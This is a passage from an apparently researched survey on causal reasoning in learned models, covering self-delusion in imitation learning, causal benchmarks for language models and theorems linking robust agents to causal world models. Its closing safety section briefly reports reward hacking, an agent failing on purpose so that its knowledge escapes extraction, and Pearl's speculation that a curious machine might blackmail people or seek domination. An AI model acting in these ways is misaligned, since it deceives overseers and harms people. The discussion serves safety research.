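A model can therefore validly learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives an example from language. A model is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell", which then becomes part of its input. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model treats the name as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeats the claim.

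### Losing and growing more confident

A longer game shows how the error can build up. One of five slot-machine arms pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model imitates the expert without knowing which arm is best.

Suppose the model's first pull, made at random, is arm 3, and the arm gives no reward. The probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 0.2 to 0.08. But the expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best arm than if it were not. If the model treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, the probability rises to 0.33.

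Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds with each method, using the exact probabilities instead of a trained network. With conditioning, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm, and in one of them the model pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds. With intervention, all three runs came to favour the best arm. These six runs are only an illustration, but trained networks make the same mistake. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent network on the expert's play. The network's choices closely followed the exact conditioning calculation, and it did much worse than the expert.

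Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, varied the noise in the expert's choices and in the feedback. A small change in either could decide whether the conditioning model eventually matched the expert or was still repeating a random first choice after 2,000 rounds. The intervening model matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

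The change is abrupt because, when the model pulls a wrong arm, it takes the pull as evidence for that arm, while the payout is usually evidence against it. In the game above, each such pull multiplies the wrong arm's odds against the best arm by 6, and the payout divides them by a geometric average of only about 1.7. If the arms paid out 95 and 5 per cent of the time instead, the payout would divide the odds by about 14, and the model would correct itself.

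Engineers have seen self-driving systems repeat their last steering or braking action. Giving a model a longer history can make this worse. In a simulated running task where only the expert knew the target speed, Swamy and colleagues found that a plain imitation learner performed worse with the last five steps than with only the current one.

The problem does not arise when there is no hidden common cause. If the model can see where the prize is, its choice adds no information about the location, so conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. The error is also small when observations soon reveal what the expert knew. According to Vuorio and colleagues, the error is large when the expert's choices are deterministic and the environment is noisy, because most of the evidence then comes from the actions.

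### The same input with two correct answers

A programmer can replace the mechanism of one variable in a circuit or a causal generative network, but a trained sequence model has no separate component for the expert's choice. Fixing the action's value also has no effect, because a sampled action is already a constant in the input. After "box 1", the correct probability of a prize is 1 if the expert opened the box and 1/2 if the model did, so no function of those words alone can be correct in both cases.

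The model must therefore distinguish the items it produced from the rest. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) describes causal interventions as tags that separate a subject's own actions from events in the world. Ortega and colleagues draw a parallel with the nervous system, which sends a copy of each motor command to the senses, and this may be why people cannot tickle themselves.

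Ortega and colleagues recommend treating x and do(x) as different symbols, but tagging actions this way is not enough unless the model is also trained on what follows the tag. With separate symbols, a sequence of three yes-or-no items has 64 possible histories instead of 8, and recordings of an expert contain only the 8 without interventions.

The correct prediction also depends on the causal order. Suppose a host waits for the player to choose a box and then puts the prize in that box. The records would look the same as the expert's, but do(A=1) would guarantee a prize in box 1.

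### Factual and counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues' solution is to let the model act during training, with an expert on hand:

1. The program draws the hidden information, such as the prize's location, and gives it to the expert and the simulated environment but not to the model.
2. The model outputs a probability for each action, and the program draws the model's action from them.
3. The expert reveals what it would have done at this point. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's action, which the program then discards. This is the counterfactual signal.
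4. The environment responds to the model's own action. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that response. This is the factual signal.
5. The model's action and the response join the history, and the next round begins.

The program blocks gradients through the sampled action, with a stop-gradient if necessary. The intervention happens in the second step, because the model's action cannot depend on the hidden information. In the training games where the model opens box 1, the prize is there half the time, so the factual signal trains it to predict 1/2. Ortega and colleagues prove that a model treats all its past actions as interventions and all observations as evidence if it is flexible enough and minimises both losses.

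The model needs no tags in this setup, since every action in its history is its own. A chatbot is harder to train this way because either the user or the chatbot might write any given word. It would need training on each word both as an observation and as an intervention.

The procedure resembles DAgger, an older algorithm in which an expert says what to do in situations the learner has reached. DAgger was designed to cover situations missing from the recordings, but self-delusion can occur without gaps in the data. In the five-arm game, every sequence of pulls and payouts sometimes occurs in the expert's play, and a model that fitted unlimited recordings perfectly would still make the error.

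Recordings alone do not allow counterfactual teaching. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording does not show what would have happened next, and another recording that contains the model's action may have a different hidden cause. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open. Vuorio and colleagues prove that unlimited recordings are enough if each is infinitely long, its hidden cause never changes, and every action is taken infinitely often in every situation. These assumptions are unrealistic, so their practical method also lets the model explore the environment. The model learns to infer the hidden cause from the environment's responses, then uses the inferred values to imitate the expert. This method clearly beat plain imitation on three simulated control tasks and matched DAgger on two of them.

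Even a perfect imitator may explore too little. Suppose a player could pay a small fee to look inside a box before choosing one. An expert who knows where the prize is would never pay it, so an imitator would not learn to pay it either. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports what may be a similar effect in language models. Five reasoning models got worse when a teacher with access to the full solution guided them on their own attempts, possibly because this suppressed the deliberation that a solver without the solution needs.

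### Retraining on the model's own actions

Douglas and colleagues propose a formal measure of delusion, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's actions when the hidden state s is known and when it is not:

λ = D_KL(p(a | s) ‖ p(a))

In the two-box game, this is log 2, or about 0.69. It is zero if the expert's actions do not depend on the hidden state. The formula describes the expert's data more than any particular model's mistakes, so in their experiment Douglas and colleagues instead compare the model's predicted probability of success with the correct probability.

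They also prove that further training removes the delusion if the data come from the model's own actions and the environment's real responses. The model acts without the hidden information, so its action a and the hidden state s are independent in the new data. Ordinary prediction then learns

P(outcome | a) = Σ_s P(outcome | a, s) P(s)

which is the back-door formula for do(a). Unlike counterfactual teaching, this requires no expert, but it does require real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's writing ends up in its next training set, relearning from it will only confirm the model's delusions.

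The experiment used a padlock with 15 switches, whose code had ten fixed settings followed by five random ones. The experts knew the whole code, so a small transformer trained on their games learned to expect success after flipping the last few switches. Its delusion score was 1.386, the score a model would get if it were certain of success when the true probability was 1/4. Further training on its own games, with failures labelled as such, reduced the score to 0.177.

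The further training hardly improved its play, however. It found the code in 16.3 per cent of games before and 17.1 per cent after. A model trained only on random play found it in 0.05 per cent, so most of the skill came from the experts' games.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error, in which a model's action serves as evidence about how well it will play later. In their example game, a player chooses a heart or a diamond three times. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and starting with a diamond wins only if all three choices are diamonds. Random players win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond. A model trained on their games and conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though after a diamond it would always choose two more and win. Each round of retraining on its own winning games doubles the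 odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1 and then 2:1.

### Language models after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own outputs and rewards the successful ones, so it should weaken self-delusion. A direct test would present the same history twice, once as an informed expert's actions and once as the model's own, and check whether the model treats only the expert's actions as evidence. The closest experiments from 2025 measure related errors instead.

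One such error is giving too much weight to an earlier answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that after receiving advice, language models changed their answer 17.2 per cent of the time if they could see their first answer and 33.2 per cent if they could not.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested a setting closer to the five-arm game. They gave Gemma 2 models histories in which a random policy had chosen among ten arms and one action was then repeated up to 100 times. The repetition was no evidence that the action was good, but the smallest model chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the largest. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of choices that went to the most frequent action from 70 to 35 per cent for histories with at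 most ten repetitions, but the share stayed high with many repetitions.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) had models keep a running total, adding one number per turn, and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The score depended only on whether the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, so earlier mistakes should not have mattered. But the more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, including models with over 200 billion parameters. In human writing, a page full of errors is good evidence of a careless author, and the models may have continued the history as such an author would.

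Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the models favor correct answers over likely continuations. Alternatively, the models may have worked out each turn from scratch because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the input. Deleting earlier turns also helped models without this training, so the second explanation plausibly accounts for at least part of the effect.

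Training on artificial mistakes does not seem to be a substitute. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that models learned to correct errors the experimenters had inserted, but not errors the models made themselves.

Reinforcement learning can also produce behaviour that resembles self-delusion but may have another cause. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on slot-machine games were more likely than the untrained model to permanently abandon the best arm. A model could do this because it counted its own pulls as evidence, or because it relied too much on a few early payouts.

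## Whether learned models understand causes

A language model that treats its own guess as evidence is wrong about the causal relation between its words and the world. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks understand causes at all, partly because they use "understand" to refer variously to correct answers, internal mechanisms or successful action. A system can have any one of these without the other two.

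### Answers, mechanisms and actions

Most benchmarks test whether a system answers interventional and counterfactual questions correctly. A high score is good evidence that the system understands causes only if it could not have memorised the answers. A printed list of correct answers to the treatment example would include 0.25 for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), but no part of the list works like the doctors' decisions or the patients' resistance.

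A system may instead have internal states that work as mechanisms, so that changing one has the effects a causal model predicts. Showing this requires intervening on activations. The earlier model with a single arrow from treatment to survival is an example, because a programmer can replace either mechanism and the change passes correctly through the network. But the model's answer for do(X=1) is wrong, and a hospital that treated everyone because of it would see survival fall.

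Finally, a system may act well when its environment changes. The evidence is good performance after a change, without retraining. A thermostat contains only a thermometer and a switch and can't answer questions, but it keeps a room at 20 degrees on cold days, on warm days and with a window open. It copes with only some changes. If an electrician connected it to a cooler instead of a heater, it would keep cooling a cold room.

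### Pearl's argument about deep learning

In 2018 Pearl argued that deep learning could not get beyond questions of association. The argument has two premises:

1. A system with only observational data and no causal model cannot answer interventional questions.
2. Deep learning systems have only observational data and no causal model.

Pearl concluded that learned models cannot answer interventional questions, however large they become. Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) reported his view that adding causal reasoning could give machines human-level intelligence.

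The causal hierarchy theorem supports the first premise if "cannot answer" means "has no grounds for its answer". A network's answer may still be right by luck or because nothing confounds the variables in question.

The second premise is much weaker. A network can represent a causal model. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum post, finds it paradoxical that Pearl says statistics cannot replace a causal model and then shows how to build one from an ordinary statistical model. But Xia and colleagues showed that representing a causal model is different from learning the right one. Assumptions built in before training can help a network learn the right one, as the simulated systems behind Do-PFN do.

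Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) point out in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* that data a network receives passively can still describe interventions, so the data need not be observational. In one of their examples, Alice in Wonderland plans for either result of eating a cake, then eats it and grows. A network trained on the book can learn from the result of this experiment without having run it. Text also contains explicit causal claims and worked counterfactuals.

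When Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked Pearl about ChatGPT, Pearl replied that he had overlooked the causal information in text. He had tested ChatGPT with a story in which a captain signals two soldiers, both fire and the prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. After some digressions and further prompting, ChatGPT answered correctly that the second soldier's shot would still have killed the prisoner.

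Agents collect interventional data by acting. Pearl put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths" because an agent learns the results of moves it has tried but cannot infer the result of an untried move or of two moves together. This limitation applies to an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each move. A network that shares parameters between moves also estimates the value of untried moves, but those estimates are not guaranteed to be right.

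Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He predicted that a question about inoculation with the same causal structure as the firing squad would need the same prompting again. In The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, another interview, he proposed a stricter test in which the system gets raw records of patients, smoking and cancer, can run experiments, and must work as a scientist without articles from the Internet. Pearl expects language models to fail, but he says that with raw data they would have the same difficulty as a human. A failure on records without experiments could therefore reflect the limits of the data as well as those of the network.

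### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept that language models sometimes answer causal questions correctly but deny that this makes the models causal. They explain the correct answers using what they call a meta SCM, a causal model whose variables include facts about other causal models.

Zečević and colleagues illustrate this with altitude and temperature. One can measure both in many places, fit a causal model and conclude that altitude affects temperature, or one can read in an encyclopedia that air gets colder higher up. For a language model, that sentence is an observation like any other, and "altitude" often appears near "colder". The model can correctly answer "What happens to the temperature if I climb?" by predicting words from such correlations, without inferring anything from temperatures. The hierarchy theorem still holds, because the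 causal assumptions were in the data. They offer this as a conjecture about why the models succeed. It would also explain the models' mistakes, since text contains false causal claims.

The paper's title says that language models "are not causal", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that a model is causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional fact, wherever the fact came from. By that standard, a model that only repeats a correct answer from its training text is causal for that question. The remaining dispute is about understanding, which Zečević and colleagues associate with learning from measurements instead of articles. But most people have also learned about altitude from others, and Pearl compares language models to students whose teachers learned from books.

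One way to test whether a model can do more than recite its training text is to use questions for which recall and reasoning give different answers. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses prompts that contain a false premise, such as that Google developed the iPhone, followed by a question about who developed it. A model that only recalled its training text would output Apple. But accepting a false premise is only the first step in counterfactual reasoning, and a model could pass this test by copying the last company mentioned.

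A model faces a harder test when the questions are about a system that its training text never explains. Pearl argues that success on such a test should be taken seriously because there are too many causal questions to store all the answers. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each of which can be set to yes, set to no, or left alone, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. A model that answers all such questions correctly, and cannot look the answers up, almost certainly computes them from something more compact than a list of answers.

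### Counterfactuals about unexplained systems

Butkus and Kriegeskorte built such a test from artificial text. They used every four-variable SCM in which each variable is a weighted sum of the earlier ones plus a constant and a little noise, and the six weights and four constants are each −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems, each with a four-letter name. One kind of text contains a system's name, interventions on up to two variables, and noisy values for all four. The other kind contains a system's name, one or two observations, up to two interventions, and the correct counterfactual mean and standard deviation of each variable.

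A 12-layer transformer learned to predict the next symbol in these texts. For 1,000 of the systems, the training texts included only the noisy data and no counterfactuals. On counterfactual questions about those systems, its predicted means were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for always giving the average answer. The error was almost the same, 0.017, for systems whose counterfactuals had appeared in training. Butkus and Kriegeskorte argue that the network must have combined what it learned about each system from data with a general procedure it learned from the other systems.

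This is strong evidence against the idea that next-word prediction can only produce recitation, and it contradicts Pearl's claim that such a network won't apply a method to a new case. It doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, because the data included labeled interventions, and examples from 58,049 systems showed how to compute counterfactuals. All the systems also shared one causal order, so the network never had to work out the direction of a causal arrow.

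Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the SCM inside the network. They trained linear decoders to read each of the ten numbers from the activations just after the system's name. In the best layer for each number, accuracy on unseen systems ranged from 50 to 100 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The network's answers were nearly perfect, so it must also have stored or computed some of this information in a way that the decoders missed.

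They then changed the activations by gradient descent until a decoder read the effect of the first variable on the second as 1 instead of 0. The network's answers changed to those implied by the altered SCM. The edit was not trained to produce those answers, so this is evidence of a working mechanism. But the published example is a single edit, in an early layer where that decoder was right less than half the time. A success rate over many edits would be more convincing.

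Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave a network all its data about a system in the prompt. Each prompt lists pairs of x and y that follow the rule y = βx + u, where u is noise and the slope β changes from prompt to prompt. The network must predict what y would have been in one chosen pair if x had been different. Suppose β is 2 and the chosen pair is (3, 5.5), so u is −0.5. If x had been 5, y would have been 9.5. Using the average noise of zero instead would give 10.

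A GPT-2-style transformer learned this task almost perfectly and needed fewer example pairs than three kinds of recurrent network. Networks with only attention layers also learned it, while one without attention did no better than always giving the average answer. Spreading a fixed total of eight attention heads over more layers reduced the error, as did training on a wider variety of systems.

The task is a true counterfactual, since the network has to carry over one case's noise. But the answer is the old y plus β times the change in x, and because nothing confounds x and y, the network can estimate β by ordinary regression without distinguishing observing x from setting it. Miller and colleagues' general result covers only mechanisms in which x and y determine the noise, so it excludes cases like the coin-toss trial.

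### Training on rules

A network can also learn causal rules from examples of those rules. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a 67-million-parameter transformer on 175,000 short texts such as "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." The training texts described chains of three to six variables, some with reversed arrows, and the tests used longer chains and graphs with branches. A second set of texts contained questions about d-separation, the test behind the do-calculus, which checks whether some variables block every path between two others.

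The table gives the accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Question | Variables | Small transformer | GPT-4 | Llama (8 billion parameters) | Llama after training on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does A cause B? (shuffled chains) | 6 | 0.86 | 0.85 | | |
| Does A cause B? (shuffled chains) | 9 | 0.76 | 0.90 | | |
| Does A cause B? (branching graphs) | 12 | 0.68 | 0.86 | | |
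| Are A and B d-separated? (branching graphs) | 5 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Are A and B d-separated? (branching graphs) | 12 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Variety in the training data mattered. A network trained only on chains with every arrow pointing forward scored 0.61 on shuffled chains of nine variables. The small transformer's performance on d-separation fell to chance on large graphs, so it had not learned a rule that works for graphs of every size.

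Questions about chains also have little to do with causes. Replacing every "causes" with "has a road to" would leave the rest of the text and the answers unchanged, because the task is to find a route through a graph. D-separation is closer to causal reasoning, since the answer depends on where two arrows meet head to head. Neither task involves probabilities or an intervention.

### The early benchmarks

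Vashishtha and colleagues then tried their fine-tuned models on Corr2Cause, a benchmark from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023). Each question describes the correlations among three to six variables and asks whether a causal claim follows. For example, if the only variables are X, Y and Z, and X and Y are each correlated with Z but not with each other, then both must cause Z.

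GPT-4 had an accuracy of 64 per cent and an F1 score of 0.29. The original Llama model had an F1 score of 0.18, which rose to 0.20 after training on d-separation and 0.37 after training on chains. The accuracies are misleading because the published precision and recall imply that only about 15 per cent of the claims follow. Answering "no" every time would therefore have been right about 85 per cent of the time, more often than any of these models.

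On CLEAR, another benchmark, training on d-separation raised Llama's accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent on yes-or-no questions about that rule, and from 33 to 50 per cent on multiple-choice ones. GPT-4 scored 63.33 and 36.67 per cent respectively. These scores are consistent with 30 questions of each type, in which case a ten-point gain would be only three more correct answers.

CLadder, from the same period, covers all three of Pearl's levels. These benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are several generations old, so their failures do not show what a frontier model of late 2026 can do. A high score today would also be hard to interpret, because the questions have been public for years and a model may have seen them in training.

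### Structure inside game-playing networks

Board games have exact rules, so researchers can check whether a network trained only on lists of moves has learned something about the game itself. Richens and Everitt describe earlier work in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT to predict legal moves in Othello and found the state of the board in its activations. When they overwrote that state, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even for boards unlike any in its training data. This result is better evidence than a test score that the network uses an internal representation of the board to predict moves.

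*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such networks also represent how moves depend on each other. In Othello, a player captures the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own, so an early move can make a later one possible. Rohekar and colleagues treat the attention weights in the last layer as the total influence of each move on later ones in a linear SCM. They derive correlations from the weights, test for conditional independence and draw a causal graph for each game. In one four-move opening, the graph correctly shows that the first move made the third possible and the first and second together made the fourth possible.

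The Othello network was trained on about 132,000 purposeful games and the chess network on about 2.9 million, but the main test used random legal games. Rohekar and colleagues scored how clearly each graph's independence tests separated related moves from unrelated ones. In both games, the networks were more likely to produce a legal next move when this score was high. Switching off low-scoring attention heads also did less harm than switching off high-scoring ones.

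Clear graphs and legal moves are only correlated, and positions that resemble the training games might produce both. Switching off heads is an intervention, but it shows only that the heads matter, not that they represent causes. Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge that the attention weights can be used only to answer questions about association, and that inferring causes from them requires further assumptions.

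Other researchers use trained sequence models in a similar way to find causal graphs. In *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, Math and Lienhart extract one from a single long sequence of events, such as a vehicle's fault codes. *Models with a Cause* proves that, under standard assumptions, existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model of a text's tokens because the tokens are ordered. Fault codes appear in the order the events happened, but text may mention an effect before its cause, as in "The patient died because the drug failed." A graph that correctly shows how those words depend on each other could therefore have an arrow from the death to the drug's failure, which reverses the medical cause and effect.

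### Learning to experiment by imitation

Pearl's proposed test would let a system run its own experiments. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network can learn to do this without running any during training. Suppose an expert always sets each variable in turn, notes which others change, and then uses the results to reach a goal. An imitator can do the same in a new system without knowing its causal graph in advance, if it copies the experiments and has learned how the expert used the results.

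Researchers trained a transformer on an expert's records from systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal graphs varied. In every training system, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The tests used systems where D was the most important influence on E, or lay on the most important path to E. The transformer had five steps to experiment and then had to make a given variable as large as possible.

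The network came close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's better than they matched four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. The network had therefore used a causal link that its training data had consistently ruled out. In another test, five of ten variables were relevant, and the network experimented on those five even when that combination had never appeared in training.

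The network must be able to intervene when it meets the new system, and Lampinen and colleagues found that observing was not enough. The expert also had no hidden information, because it learned about each system through experiments that the imitator could repeat. The self-delusion described in the previous section therefore did not arise.

Written explanations helped in more complex tasks. If two features always occur together in the training examples, the examples can't show which one matters, but an explanation can identify it. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. When given a few examples of experiments with explanations, it applied their strategy to new cases.

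### What robust action requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a system that copes with every change must have a causal model, in the sense that anyone who observed its choices under enough changes could work out the model from them. A thermostat can cope with a few changes without one.

In their setting, an agent makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. A shift is an intervention on the environment. It may set a variable to a constant, transform its value or choose between such changes at random. The agent is told which shift has occurred but does not train under it. Its regret is the best possible expected payoff minus its own expected payoff.

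The treatment example shows how choices reveal causes. An agent bets on whether a patient will survive and wins 1 if it is right. With probability q, someone makes sure that the patient survives, and otherwise someone gives the patient the drug. The patient's chance of survival is then

(1 − q) × 0.25 + q

The best bet changes from death to survival when the probability of survival passes one half, at q = 1/3. An observer who sees the agent switch there can solve for the unknown 0.25. If the alternative is to withhold the drug, the agent switches at q = 1/6, and the observer can solve for 0.40. The observer can therefore work out the drug's effect from the agent's bets without asking about it.

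An agent that relied on the observed survival rate of 0.741 would bet that everyone given the drug would survive. It would win a quarter of the time instead of three quarters.

Richens and Everitt prove that the best decisions under all such shifts determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff, including variables the agent cannot observe. If the agent is slightly imperfect, an observer can recover an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the regret. In the betting example, an agent with regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between q = 0.30 and q = 0.37, which places the drug's survival rate between 0.21 and 0.29. The recovered model may also omit weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any shift.

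The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must cope with shifts in every relevant variable. One that copes with fewer shifts may reveal only part of the model, like the thermostat.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment.
- The decision must not affect the environment in ways that change the payoff. This allows bets and diagnoses but excludes treatment. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title announces this extension.
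- A few finely balanced systems are exceptions. For instance, a variable that changes only how much the payoff varies, and not its average, never affects the best decision.

These results make Pearl's argument more precise. If the training data and built-in assumptions don't determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee an agent that copes with all these shifts. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment. To judge risks there without trial and error, a doctor or a medical AI would need to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

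The theorem concerns what an observer could calculate from the agent's decisions. It doesn't show that the agent contains separate mechanisms or could answer a causal question. A huge table listing the right decision for every shift would meet the theorem's conditions. Robust action therefore guarantees that the causal information is present, but only tests on activations can show how a network stores and uses it.

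### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The paper responds to an old argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to the world without a model of it.

The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see the current one, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a series of up to n steps, such as reaching certain states in order. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine the probability P of moving from any state to any other after a given action, with an error of at most

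√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

To find P, an observer gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. For example, the agent may choose to aim for a door to open at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or more than 30 times. Its choice suggests whether the chance of the door opening is below or above about 0.3. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.25 for goals of 11 steps and 0.08 for goals of 101 steps. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 must have a model accurate to about 0.03 if its goals have 5,001 steps.

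Agents that optimize only for the next step don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that makes the best choice whatever the transition probability is, so that probability cannot be inferred from its choices.

The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents managed longer goals.

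The recovered model is only partly causal, because it predicts the results of the agent's own actions, which are interventions, but not of interventions on other variables. Suppose the state includes air pressure and a barometer reading. An agent can predict both after each of its actions without knowing which affects the other, and those predictions are enough for any goal as long as nothing else changes. But if someone moves the needle by hand, the agent needs to know which affects the other to predict whether the pressure will change. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

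They also criticise using interventions on activations as proof of a world model. They say that an experimenter who assumes the agent will respond sensibly to an edited state comes close to assuming the causal model in advance. The criticism is weaker when the test could have failed, as Ehrlich and colleagues' belief edits did for one type of agent.

### Why safety researchers care

Several proposals for safe AI need a causal model of the system's environment. Richens and Everitt list formal definitions of harm, intent, deception and manipulation that depend on one. Harm, for example, is usually defined by comparing how someone fares with how they would have fared otherwise, which is a counterfactual. Other proposals use a world model to check a plan before an agent carries it out, or to avoid giving the agent an incentive to do something its designers don't want.

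Critics doubt that anyone can learn causal models accurate enough to make such methods practical. One reply, based on the theorems, is that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned such a model, and people could extract it. According to Richens and colleagues, the extracted model would become more accurate as agents got better at long tasks. They also expect reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what its designers intended, to be a more serious problem on long tasks. Their method needs only the agent's choices, so it would work even if a company kept the network's weights private.

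These results are still far from a usable safety tool. The 2025 theorem covers only environments the agent can observe completely, and Richens and colleagues leave a scalable method to future research. They also stress that the theorem proves the agent's choices encode a model, but does not prove that the agent plans with it. The existing method recovers how the environment works, whereas an overseer may need to know what the agent believes, including its mistakes. An agent could also know much more than its choices reveal. If it failed on purpose, the guarantee would no longer apply, because the theorem assumes competent behaviour.

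Pearl worries that causal understanding could be dangerous. In the interview with The Peterman Post, he says that a machine as curious as a child would want to control its environment, which includes people. It could learn what they fear and use it to blackmail them. Pearl told Mackenzie that machines will eventually use counterfactuals to judge their own past choices, as people do when they feel regret. He was not confident that this would stop a machine from trying to dominate the world.
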